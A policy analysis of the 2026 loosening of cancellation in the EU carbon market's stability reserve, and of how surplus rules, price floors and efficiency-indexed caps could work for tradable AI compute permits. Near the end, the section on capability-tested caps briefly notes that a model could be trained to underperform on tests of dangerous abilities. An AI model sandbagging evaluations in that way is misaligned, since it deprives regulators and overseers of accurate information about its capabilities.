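On 1 April the Commission proposed to end cancellation but keep the thresholds and the intake rate unchanged. It handled this change separately because the wider reform, planned for July, could take up to two years to pass, and the EU would cancel more allowances each January in the meantime. The Commission presented the proposal as a conclusion of its regular review of the reserve and cited feedback from a majority of governments.

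Parliament's environment committee voted on 10 September to keep cancellation but raise the limit to 650 million from March 2027. The vote was 43 to 21, with six abstentions, according to oEnergetice.cz's *European Parliament committee wants to continue cancelling emissions allowances* (2026). Pierfrancesco Maran, the Italian Social Democrat who led work on the file, called this the right balance between climate ambition and competitiveness. Alexandr Vondra, a Czech member of the conservative ECR group, objected that a stored allowance is an insurance policy and that a cancelled one "is gone forever".

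ECR Group's *Vondra on MSR1 EU ETS* added that the committee's position would further reduce supply, which is true only compared with the Commission's proposal. The law in force cancelled everything above 400 million, so the committee, like the Commission, was loosening the rule. The full Parliament adopted the 650 million limit as its negotiating position on 15 September.

National governments wanted to go further. Their mandate of 23 September would have suspended cancellation until the end of 2030 and then set a limit of 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The negotiators needed less than a month to settle:

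| Position | Cancellation until the end of 2030 | Cancellation from 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 1 April | None | None |
| Parliament, 15 September | Above 650 million from March 2027 | Above 650 million |
| Council, 23 September | None | Above 800 million |
| Deal, 20 October | Above 700 million once in force | Above 700 million, possibly falling later |

The Council's version would have differed from the Commission's only in the 2030s. Graichen and colleagues expected the reserve to hold about 1,000 million allowances at the end of 2030 if cancellation stopped, so the Council's limit would have led to a single cancellation of roughly 200 million in 2031. Under the final deal, cancellation continues throughout, as Parliament wanted, and the limit is closer to Parliament's figure. The deal also takes effect immediately, as the Council wanted, which affects the 247 million allowances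 that the EU would otherwise cancel in January 2027.

Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions. Votemap breaks the vote down by political group:

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP (centre-right) | 132 | 0 | 27 |
| S&D (centre-left) | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew (liberal) | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| Greens/EFA | 45 | 0 | 1 |
| ECR (conservative) | 7 | 6 | 63 |
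| PfE (far right) | 9 | 53 | 14 |
| ESN (far right) | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| The Left | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The rest of the votes came from members outside these groups. The Greens voted almost unanimously for a looser rule, and most of the ECR abstained even though Vondra had attacked the decision to keep cancellation. Both choices make sense given the alternatives. A defeat would have left the limit at 400 million for the time being, which the ECR liked even less than 700 million. For the Greens, the deal ended the risk that Parliament and the Council would abolish cancellation.

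Despite the vote, the limit remains 400 million until the decision to change it takes effect. As of 25 November, the Council still had to adopt that decision formally, according to Szombathy (2026) in *Reform von CO₂-Emissionshandel*. The Council had promised in a letter of 28 October to accept Parliament's text, so a refusal would be very surprising.

### Did the rule end the argument or only move it?

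Supporters of automatic rules can point out that even in 2026, with leaders demanding cheaper energy, neither the April proposal nor the positions Parliament and the Council took in September changed the withdrawals. Politicians argued over how many allowances the EU should keep after withdrawing them, and the EU went on withholding allowances every month while they negotiated. The resulting change will reduce cancellations once, by about 300 million allowances, which is modest compared with the almost 3.5 billion the EU had already cancelled.

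A sceptic would point out that majorities tightened the rule in 2015, 2018 and 2023, when they wanted a tighter market, and loosened it in 2026, when they wanted relief. On this view, the reserve survived its first years because it produced what most governments wanted anyway, and its formula has never had to withstand a determined majority.

Legislators extended the 24% rate in 2023, when the average auction price was €83.60 and Europe had recently been through an energy crisis. They loosened the rule in 2026, when the price was lower. This does not fit the simplest version of the sceptical view, that legislators tolerate the rule only while carbon is cheap. The difference by 2026 was weaker political support for climate policy, and no formula can stop legislators from changing it when that support weakens.

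The history of the reserve for ETS2, the new market for heating and road fuels, supports the sceptics more clearly. In July 2025, 19 governments called for a smooth start to that market, and a plan to double the reserve's release of allowances at high prices followed, Mondo Visione reported. Ministers gave the plan final approval in October 2026, more than a year before trading begins, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). Legislators have therefore changed both reserves before they began operating, tightening supply under the original reserve and making it easier to loosen under the ETS2 reserve.

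The evidence suggests that the formula has determined the yearly quantities, while legislators have decided the formula itself every three to five years. This is an improvement over backloading, because a majority that dislikes one year's withdrawal has to change the law to stop it. But traders who buy allowances for the 2030s cannot assume that today's formula will still apply then, and their doubts can move the price long before legislators change anything.

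### What made the reserve hard to undo

The rule's most useful protection was probably that it continues if legislators do nothing. In 2026 those who wanted to stop cancellation had to find a majority in Parliament and a qualified majority of governments before January, while those who liked the old limit could wait. This helps explain why Parliament kept so much of its position. The default worked against the 24% intake rate, which had an expiry date. Its supporters had to win a new vote to keep it in 2023, and they will have to win another to keep it after 2030. A temporary clause makes a strict rule easier to adopt, but it gives opponents the advantage when it expires.

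Regular reviews have had mixed effects. The 2015 law required the Commission to review the reserve at fixed intervals, which gave critics a date to wait for and a reason not to demand changes every year. The 2021 review led to the 2023 reform. But a scheduled review also reopens the rule to change whatever the political conditions at the time. The one due in 2026 coincided with an energy price shock, and the Commission used it to justify a quick change before publishing the full analysis.

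Revenue also gives governments reasons both to keep the rule and to reopen it. Each withdrawal leaves governments fewer allowances to auction, but scarcer allowances sell for more. Selling 100 allowances at €8 raises €800, while selling 60 at €65 raises €3,900, so treasuries have had a reason to defend scarcity since the price rose. But selling the allowances stored in the reserve would bring in cash at once. At the average price of early 2026, a reserve of 400 million was worth about €30 billion, and one of 700 million would be worth about €53 billion. Cancellation, which Vondra objected to, makes the withdrawal credible because it permanently removes the temptation to sell. Raising the reserve's limit leaves more allowances for a future government to sell.

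Majority voting let the EU create the reserve over the objections of six governments, and it let a different majority loosen the rule eleven years later. In the years between, the rule was protected because it still bound the losing side. The EU withheld allowances from Poland's auctions like everyone else's, and after the 2018 judgment Poland had no other court where it could challenge the law itself. Governments that disliked the reserve could try to win the next vote, but they could not opt out. Britain could leave the system only by leaving the EU.

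## Building a surplus rule into a cap on AI compute

No government or treaty has yet set a total for AI compute and shared it out as permits. A few proposals would do so, while most would limit single training runs or clusters of chips. A rule like the Market Stability Reserve adjusts supply according to the surplus of permits, so it could apply only to proposals that issue permits for a total.

### Limits on single runs and clusters

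A 2023 draft treaty for a "global compute cap" would have banned AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. (A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one basic step of arithmetic.) Developers of systems above 10²¹ FLOP would have had to show that they followed safety rules. Governments would have met at least once a year to review the upper limit, because better algorithms would let developers build dangerous systems with less compute.

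*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. The draft would monitor runs starting at 10²² FLOP, about what 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in a week.

Neither limit can produce a surplus. A developer that trains a model with 4 × 10²³ FLOP cannot save the unused 6 × 10²³ and add it to its next run. If either limit turns out to be too loose, somebody has to choose a lower one. The 2023 draft left this to the yearly meetings and later to a new agency, and the 2025 draft leaves it to the judgement of a technical body.

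*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), one of the newer proposals that do not start from compute, defines pacing as controlling when developers may build AIs above a specified level of capability. This approach also has no permits for a surplus rule to count.

### Totals shared out as permits

Tradable permits would be an unusual way to cap AI compute. Weisbach (2023) notes in *Regulatory Trading* that regulators rarely use trading outside environmental and natural resources law, with isolated exceptions such as taxi licences and airport landing slots. Three recent proposals would nevertheless use it for AI.

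The proposal closest to a carbon market is in Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published by the World Economic Forum in February 2026. A regulator would cap the total compute that developers may use in high-stakes training runs and auction tradable permits. The permits would be "risk-weighted", so a developer with better safeguards would need fewer of them for the same run. If a run takes 100 units of compute and an independent evaluation lowers the developer's multiplier from 1 to 0.8, the developer needs 80 permits instead of 100 and can sell the other 20. Better safety scores therefore allow more compute under the same number of permits.

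Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, would cover only inference, the running of finished models for users, because they think a limit on all computing would hurt research. Their main aims are to save energy and help smaller companies compete. Companies would receive free allowances, measured in units of electric power, according to the formula

allowances = FLOP used × benchmark × assistance factor.

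The benchmark is the power an efficient company needs per FLOP. The regulator can use the assistance factor to favour or penalise a company. Companies may sell or bank unused allowances.

Because allocation follows use, this system does not fix a total. A company that doubles its computing eventually receives twice as many allowances. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and expect this to reduce total computing. But if the benchmark and a company's power use per FLOP both halve, its allowances cover as many FLOP as before.

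They also prove that companies compute less under their system, but the proof assumes that the permit price is positive. In their model, if each FLOP costs a company an amount a in electricity and equipment, the company uses (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) FLOP, where k describes how fast extra computing improves its models. If each FLOP also requires a permit worth b, the company uses (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = 0.01, the company uses 10 FLOP without permits and 5 if the permit price is 0.03. If a surplus pushes the permit price to zero, use returns to 10 and the cap has no effect.

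The most ambitious proposal is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026. It recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China reach this deal in 2029. Governments would cap the production of computing hardware and robots rather than the use of chips. According to a review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, production could still quadruple each year, and the American cap in 2032 would be the equivalent of 5 billion H100 chips. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) quotes the plan as selling permits "to the highest bidder" and letting owners trade them freely. The revenue would pay for a citizens' dividend.

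### No proposal adjusts its own supply

None of Christoph's article, Bornstein and Bedi's framework or the published accounts of Plan A includes a rule that reduces supply when permits go unused. Christoph comes closest to the problem, warning that carbon markets suffered from too many permits. The article says European regulators then "tightened the cap", without mentioning the reserve, and does not explain how a compute regulator would avoid issuing too many permits.

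Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that under Plan A, if the output of consumer chips seemed on track to roughly double, governments might have to bring those chips under cap-and-trade, redesign them so that nobody can use them to train AI, or both. This would extend the cap to more chips without changing the number of permits for those already covered, and governments would still have to decide to do it.

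*AI 2040 is it actually a deal* criticizes Plan A for having no procedures for settling disagreements between governments. One of the plan's authors replied that nations would have to "muddle through" case by case. If governments could agree on a formula for the supply of permits, it would settle at least one recurring dispute in advance.

### Translating the parts of the reserve

Each part of the EU's rule has a rough counterpart in a system of compute permits:

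| Part | EU carbon market | Compute permits |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Allowances and their owners | Permits and their owners, and the chips that can use them up |
| Verified use | Yearly emissions reports | Metered computing, with checks at data centres |
| Surplus count | Allowances issued minus emissions and cancellations | Permits issued minus verified use and cancellations |
| Thresholds | 833 and 400 million | Percentages of the current cap |
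| Intake | Up to 24% of the surplus a year | A share of the surplus every month or quarter |
| Withheld permits | Stored up to a limit, then cancelled | Cancelled immediately |

A ledger of permits is easy to build, but a register of chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight international agreements, seven of which would nonetheless set up such a register. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI could place only 15% of the chips in specific data centres, though it had looked only for large ones. If chips are missing from the register, a cap can fail even when the surplus count looks right.

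Verifying use partly involves checking usage records, and Christoph points out that cloud providers already record how long each customer uses each chip. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says a verification system could confirm the size and speed of training and inference computing, among other things. Koopmanschap and Barten describe tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and inspectors who rerun a sample of the declared work. Hidden computing would inflate the surplus count, just as hidden emissions do in the EU.

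If permits were risk-weighted, the regulator would have to multiply each run's compute by the developer's risk multiplier before subtracting it from the permit count. Otherwise, a run of 100 units with a multiplier of 0.8 would reduce the count by 100 permits, even though the developer had used only 80.

Developers that sign contracts for data centres years ahead will want to hold some permits in advance, much as power companies do, so the rule should allow some surplus. The thresholds for that surplus should rise and fall with the cap. If the cap quadruples every year, as in Plan A, a fixed threshold equal to 10% of the cap will be only 2.5% of it a year later. If the cap falls, a fixed threshold becomes too generous, as the EU's threshold of 833 million soon will.

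If permits expire at the end of each period, no stock of unused permits builds up. The regulator can instead measure the share of each period's permits that goes unused. If it issues 100 permits for a year and developers use 80, that share is 20%. The rule could then be to issue fewer permits for the next period whenever the share is above, say, 10%.

### Four years of permits

Suppose a regulator issues 100 permits a year, each for one unit of compute. Developers want to use 80 units a year for three years, and then 130 in the fourth because a new kind of model has become worth training. If they can save permits without limit, they will have 60 left over at the end of year three. They can then use up to 160 units in year four, which covers the 130 they want, so the cap doesn't limit them in any year.

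Now the regulator adds an intake rule. At the end of each year it counts the saved permits, and if there are more than 10, it issues fewer the next year. The reduction is 24% of the saved permits or the number above 10, whichever is smaller. The regulator cancels the permits it withholds.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits issued | 100.0 | 95.2 | 91.6 | 88.8 |
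| Compute used | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 130.0 |
| Permits saved at the end of the year | 20.0 | 35.2 | 46.8 | 5.5 |

The rule cancels 24.5 permits, but developers can still use as many as 135.5 units in year four, which again covers everything they want. An intake rate that gradually shrank the EU's surplus is too low here, because the slack lasts only three years before demand jumps. The rate would have to be above about 31% a year for the cap to limit computing in year four.

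| What happens to unused permits | Most compute allowed in year 4 | Compute used in year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep them all | 160 | 130 |
| Developers keep them, and the regulator withholds 24% of the total from the next issue | 135.5 | 130 |
| Developers keep them, and the regulator withholds everything above 10 | 110 | 110 |
| They expire at the end of the year | 100 | 100 |
| They expire, and each issue is smaller than the last by 24% of the permits that expired | 88.8 | 88.8 |

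Withholding everything above the threshold works much better than withholding 24%. It also removes the advantage of preparing for the burst, at least for developers as a group. If they use less in year three and save ten more permits, the regulator issues ten fewer in year four, and the maximum is still 110.

Expiry sets the tightest limit without any surplus rule, but it encourages waste. A developer with 20 permits that expire in December may as well use them on any computing that is worth the cost of the electricity. The last design in the table makes this worse because unused permits also reduce future supply, which would give developers a reason to run pointless calculations. Expiry also fits badly with training runs that continue past the end of the year. Permits that last 18 months would reduce that problem, but would let developers carry a small surplus into the next year.

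### Why saved compute permits are riskier than saved allowances

Warming depends mainly on total CO2 emissions, so it matters little whether a factory emits a tonne in year one or year four. Banking permits therefore does little harm as long as the total is right. Compute is different if the cap is meant to slow the arrival of dangerous capabilities. A developer that saves permits for three years can use them all in one training run and produce a model that nobody could have trained with a single year's permits. Using little compute in earlier years doesn't make that model any less dangerous. A saved permit may also yield more capability later, as algorithms improve.

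Banking is even more worrying when the permits belong to rival states. Suppose two states each receive 50 permits a year, and State A uses all of its permits while State B uses 30 a year. After three years State B has saved 60 permits and may lawfully use 110 in year four, compared with State A's 50. The cap would therefore allow State B to start the kind of race that both governments had signed it to prevent. State A would see the stock of permits building up and would have to guess what it was for.

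The need for chips reduces the danger, because a developer that has been running 80 units of hardware cannot quickly expand to 160, however many permits it has saved. This protection is strong if the cap covers all computing, but weak in Christoph's system, which covers only high-stakes training. There, a developer could move chips from serving customers to training and cover the run with saved permits.

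A surplus also matters less when the cap grows quickly. If the cap rises from 100 to 400, 1,600 and then 6,400, and developers leave 20% unused in each of the first three years, they save 420 permits. That is under 7% of the cap in year four, compared with 60% if the cap stays at 100. In Plan A, a bank of unused production permits would be a minor problem as long as the cap kept quadrupling. It would matter much more if governments later froze the cap to stop AI progress, because developers could keep building chips with their saved permits.

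A regulator could also combine the cap on total compute with a limit on each training run. That would keep a developer from putting all its saved permits into one model, although the developer could still train several models at once.

### Finding permits to withhold

The EU withholds allowances by auctioning fewer of them. A treaty that gave each state a fixed quota of compute would have no auctions to reduce. Bornstein and Bedi's system also has no auctions, because it gives out every allowance for free.

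Quotas are still a likely starting point. The US government has already tried something similar for chips with its AI Diffusion Framework, which set "who can import advanced semiconductors and how many", as well as where buyers could use them, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. The government has since withdrawn the rule, as CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* notes. In Plan A each country has its own cap, and according to the review of the plan, these caps will probably be the hardest part to negotiate. A limit per person would cut China's lead over the United States in robots, while the United States would object to shares based on what each country has when the deal begins.

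Negotiators could create something to withhold in at least four ways:

| Method | What the regulator withholds | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Auction part of the cap from the start | Permits due for auction | Whoever receives the auction revenue |
| Hold back part of the cap, and issue it only when permits are scarce | Permits that nobody has received | Every state, through a smaller quota from the start |
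| Reduce the next year's quotas by a formula | A slice of every quota | Every state, whether or not it saved permits |
| Shrink saved permits at the end of each year | A slice of every saved permit | Whoever saved them |

An auction is closest to the EU's design, but the auctioned share has to be big enough. To stop the bank from growing, the regulator must withhold as many permits each year as developers leave unused, which is 20 in the example. If it auctions only 10 of the 100 permits, it can withhold at most 10, so the bank still grows by at least 10 a year, however high the intake rate. Negotiators cannot know the future excess, so they should auction more permits than they expect the regulator to withhold. States may resist because they would have to pay for permits they could have demanded for free.

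Holding back a share of permits has a political advantage, because the permits stay out of use if governments can't agree on anything later. But if the regulator stores them, it could end up releasing them all at once. Suppose it holds back 20 permits a year. In year four it has 80, and the jump in demand makes permits scarce, which is the condition for releasing them. Developers could then use 160 units, as many as with unlimited banking. To prevent this, the regulator would have to cancel each year's held-back permits if nobody needed them that year.

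Reducing quotas by a formula requires no auction and keeps the states' relative shares the same, so it would not reopen the argument over who gets how much. The EU divides withdrawals among its members in a similar way. But formula cuts work badly between rivals who do not trade permits. After year one in the two-state example, State B has 20 saved permits, and a 24% rule takes 2.4 permits from each state's next quota. State A has to reduce its computing because it saved nothing, while State B still has plenty of permits. In a carbon market, State A would buy some from State B, but a government that sees AI as a contest for power might refuse to sell at any price.

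Shrinking saved permits avoids this. If each permit that a state carries into the next year becomes 0.76 of a permit, the 20 left after year one become 15.2. By year four the total available is 135.5, the same as with a 24% intake, but the loss falls on the state that saved permits. State B could use 85.5 units in year four instead of 110, and State A would keep its full 50. A higher discount would reduce the burst further, and a discount of 100% is the same as expiry. But discounting gives holders less reason to save, so they use more compute early on.

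This last method looks best for quotas between rival states, because it needs neither an auction nor trade. But it does need a body to keep the official ledger. If each government issues its own permits, as Plan A's national caps might allow, a state could refuse to reduce its own bank of permits. The EU faced less of this risk because its members had already accepted majority voting and a common court.

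### Few buyers and hoarded permits

Most firms in the EU's carbon market are too small to influence the price. Bornstein and Bedi describe the market for advanced AI as an oligopoly, dominated by a handful of companies. They expect allowance sales to help smaller companies but do not consider that a large company might buy allowances to keep them from a competitor.

A leading AI developer may gain a great deal by keeping permits from a rival, whereas a steelmaker gains little by withholding an allowance because its rival can buy another from thousands of sellers. Suppose an AI developer needs 20 permits for a training run that would reduce the leader's profits by $5 billion, and only 20 spare permits exist. If they cost $100 million each, the leader can block the run by buying them all for $2 billion, and it still owns the permits afterwards.

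A surplus rule would make such hoarding more effective. The regulator would count hoarded permits like any other unused permits, mistake the hoarding for weak demand, and issue fewer permits. In the version that withholds one new permit for each unused permit above 10, a leader that buys and hoards 30 permits deprives its rivals of 50, because the regulator withholds another 20.

Hoarding permits reduces computing only until the permits are used, and the developer holding them is the one best able to use them in a later burst of computing. Hoarding also concentrates control of AI in fewer companies, which Plan A is meant to prevent. Under the plan, developers would publish all their research so that dozens of companies could catch up, which would reduce the problem by adding buyers.

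A limit on the permits one company may hold would help more directly, as long as the regulator counts subsidiaries and close partners together. Expiring or shrinking permits also make hoarding expensive, since the leader has to buy again every year. At an annual discount of 24%, a hoard of 20 permits loses 4.8 in the first year. Expiry is the more reliable defence against hoarding, even though it wastes some compute. A holding limit would do less among states, because a quota already gives each one a large block of permits.

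### A faster count, or a price floor

A yearly count like the EU's would be too slow for AI. Growiec and colleagues cite an estimate that the total computing power used for frontier AI doubles every six months. Under the EU's rule, withdrawals begin 8 months after the date of the count and end 20 months after it. If demand for permits also doubled every six months, it would be about two and a half times its level at the count when withdrawals began, and about ten times that level when they ended.

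Delay also weakens the rule in slower markets. If every withdrawal in the example came a year later, developers could use 145.6 units in year four instead of 135.5. Meters allow monthly or quarterly counts, but the regulator would have to convert the intake rate to match. A rate of 24% a year equals about 6.6% a quarter, while removing half of the bank within six months takes about 29% a quarter. Verification would then be the slow step, since inspectors need time to check what developers report.

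If the regulator auctions permits with a price floor and cancels any it doesn't sell, it doesn't need to count the surplus. In the first three years of the example, developers need only 80 permits a year. Even with a low floor, developers who don't expect their needs to jump later buy only 80, and the regulator cancels the other 20. Developers therefore have no saved permits in year four and can use at most 100 units.

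A floor is less useful against a burst that developers have planned. If they know they will want 130 units in year four, they can buy 30 extra permits in earlier years at the floor price, an expense a well-funded company would hardly notice. The floor removes permits that nobody wants at that price, while expiry or a discount on saved permits also limits those that developers are saving for later use.

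The regulator should be more careful with a price ceiling. In a carbon market, selling extra permits at a high price protects firms from a cost shock. Under a compute cap, the price is likely to be highest when developers are racing to train a new kind of model, so a ceiling would add permits then.

Training runs also make the permit price harder to interpret. Half of the permits for a large run may be worth almost nothing to a developer that cannot get the rest. Bloomberg's *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025) recommends combinatorial auctions for computing time, in which buyers bid for whole packages, such as an uninterrupted stretch in one data centre. A permit auction could work the same way, but package bids would not give a single price per permit. The regulator would have to set a minimum price for each package, based on the number of permits in it.

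With few bidders, participants would also bid strategically around the trigger price, as they did in the four-bidder laboratory auctions modelled on RGGI. An auction among five or six AI developers would be much closer to that experiment than to the EU's carbon market. A hard price floor is still fairly robust if the regulator cancels every unsold permit, because bidders who hold out for a lower price get nothing.

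## When every compute permit is used and the cap still fails

Surplus rules and price floors both respond to permits that developers don't want. But a compute cap can also fail when developers use every permit, because algorithms improve every year and let them build more capable models with the same amount of compute. A carbon cap still limits harm when firms use every permit, because a tonne of CO2 does roughly the same harm whenever a factory emits it.

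Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the compute a developer uses by how much more efficient current methods are than those of a base year. If a model that took 100 units to train in the base year now takes 50, efficiency has doubled, and 100 units of compute used today count as 200 units of effective compute.

Suppose that efficiency doubles every year, that a regulator issues 100 permits a year for one unit of compute each, and that developers use them all:

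| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute per permit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Effective compute with 100 permits a year | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Effective compute if a release rule adds 10 permits a year | 100 | 220 | 440 | 880 |
| Permits that would keep effective compute at 100 | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |

The surplus is zero in every year, so an intake rule like the EU's withholds no permits while effective compute grows eightfold. The regulator would have to halve the cap every year to keep effective compute constant.

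A release rule makes the problem worse. The EU auctions extra allowances when few unused ones are left, because that is a sign of scarcity. Under a compute cap, permits may be scarce because better algorithms have made each one more valuable. Releasing 10 stored permits a year in response adds supply just when each permit allows more capability. A compute regulator that copies the EU's intake rule should therefore leave out the release rule.

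Efficiency gains would produce a surplus only if developers used them to save compute. A developer content with last year's level of capability would need half as many permits this year, and the intake rule would then remove the rest. But the computing power used for frontier AI has doubled about every six months, according to the estimate that Growiec and colleagues cite, even as algorithms improved. Developers competing to build the best model will probably use every permit they can get.

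### How fast algorithms improve

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites an older research estimate that better algorithms for language models had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Developers have changed their training methods a great deal since then, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Patel and Han (2026) ran a newer experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on different combinations of the two and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total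 is a factor of about 44, or 1.88 per year, which is close to the yearly doubling in the example.

That budget is 100,000 times smaller than the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the draft treaties would ban training runs, and gains at that scale may not carry over to large models. The experiment also leaves out companies' secret methods and everything they do to a model after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text.

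More recent data come from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models, which measures how badly they predict text they have not seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. (Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale, and log-perplexity is another name for the loss.)

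*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) for the AI evaluation organisation METR, fits two connected straight lines to the loss figures. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of code from OpenAI's own software. On the fitted lines, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

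This doesn't mean that algorithms now improve seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. To work out the gain in efficiency, we would need to know how much compute went into each model. Still, efficiency probably matters a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers it a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

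The steeper line also covers less than a year and may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep fall is mostly OpenAI catching up. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models split text into pieces. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

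Two indices of what finished models can do don't show the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A METR research note of 5 December offers the hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

Doubling every year is therefore a reasonable round number to use in examples, but none of these measurements is good enough to justify fixing a rate in a treaty for many years.

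### A cap that falls on a schedule

The simplest response is to reduce the number of permits by a fixed percentage each year. If efficiency doubles every d months, effective compute stays constant when the yearly cut is

1 − 2^(−12/d).

This gives an annual cut in the cap of 60% for a doubling time of nine months, 50% for twelve and 29% for twenty-four. These are all far larger than the EU's 4.3% cut to its carbon cap in 2024.

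Under a schedule, the regulator only has to count permits. It does not have to wait for a measurement of efficiency, and developers cannot manipulate one. The cuts also continue even if governments agree on nothing further, which was probably the most useful protection for the EU's reserve.

The weakness is that errors accumulate. Suppose the cap starts at 100 permits and halves every year, so that 3.1 are left after five years:

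| Actual doubling time of efficiency | Effective compute after five years |
|---|---|
| 9 months | 317 |
| 12 months | 100 |
| 24 months | 18 |

If algorithms improve faster than negotiators expected, the cap gets looser every year even though the number of permits keeps falling. If they improve more slowly, the cap ends up banning computing that was allowed at the start. The second error may be more likely under a strict cap, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. A cap that halves every year would probably slow the progress its schedule assumes.

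Developers would also press governments to stop the cuts. A company whose data centre exactly matched its first-year permits could use only an eighth of it after three years.

### A cap indexed to measured efficiency

A regulator could instead measure efficiency each year and divide the original cap by the gain since the base year. If 40 units of compute now achieve what 100 did in the base year, efficiency has risen by a factor of 2.5, and an original cap of 100 permits becomes 40. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares this idea to adjusting for inflation, but notes that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute. The measured gain depends on which measure of performance the regulator holds constant.

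Patel and Han's experiment shows roughly how efficiency could be measured. A measuring body would train models with old and new methods and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same score. It would have to do this at a larger scale than the experiment did, and with methods that companies don't publish. Those companies would gain by withholding their best methods. If true efficiency has risen fourfold but the methods they hand over show only a doubling, the cap falls to 50 permits, and effective compute is 200 instead of 100.

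Delay matters too. In this example, efficiency doubles in the first year, quadruples in the second and doubles again in the third. The table gives effective compute under three rules:

| | At the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Cap halves every year | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Cap follows last year's measured efficiency | 100 | 200 | 400 | 200 |
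| Cap follows last year's efficiency and assumes it has doubled since | 100 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The schedule never corrects for the jump in the second year, so effective compute stays at twice the intended level. An index based on last year's measurement corrects for the jump a year later, but it always lags behind ordinary progress, which also leaves effective compute at twice the intended level. The combined rule, which assumes a doubling for the year not yet measured and corrects the assumption afterwards, works best.

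Even the combined rule would be too slow if progress became much faster. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, made partly by AI, could come as early as 2027. If efficiency rose sixteenfold in a year, the combined rule would let effective compute reach 800 before the next correction. Measuring every quarter would limit the overshoot, but only if the measuring body could finish its training experiments that quickly.

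### A cap tied to capability tests

Scheduled and indexed caps both limit an input. A regulator could also watch the output, and freeze or lower the cap when models reach set scores on capability tests. This would cover progress from any source, including reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

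Independent evaluators would have to run the tests, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* lists reasons this is difficult. No standard method exists, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. Models may have seen the test questions in training. A developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The score also depends on how much compute the model may use for each answer, so the rule would have to fix that amount.

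Timing is the biggest problem. A test can show that a model is dangerous only after someone has trained it, and lowering the cap at that point affects only later models. If progress jumps, a single training run within the cap could produce a model that passes several levels at once. Developers may also find ways to improve the model after the test. The law article cites estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. The regulator should therefore leave a wide safety margin by lowering the cap well before models reach the level it wants to prevent.

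Pretraining loss is easier to measure and is available before reinforcement learning begins. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Pachocki would have each company adopt "common limits" on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and also published the company's loss figures.

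But a limit on loss misses much of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. So a limit set just beyond GPT-4's loss would have barely restrained OpenAI while it developed reasoning models.

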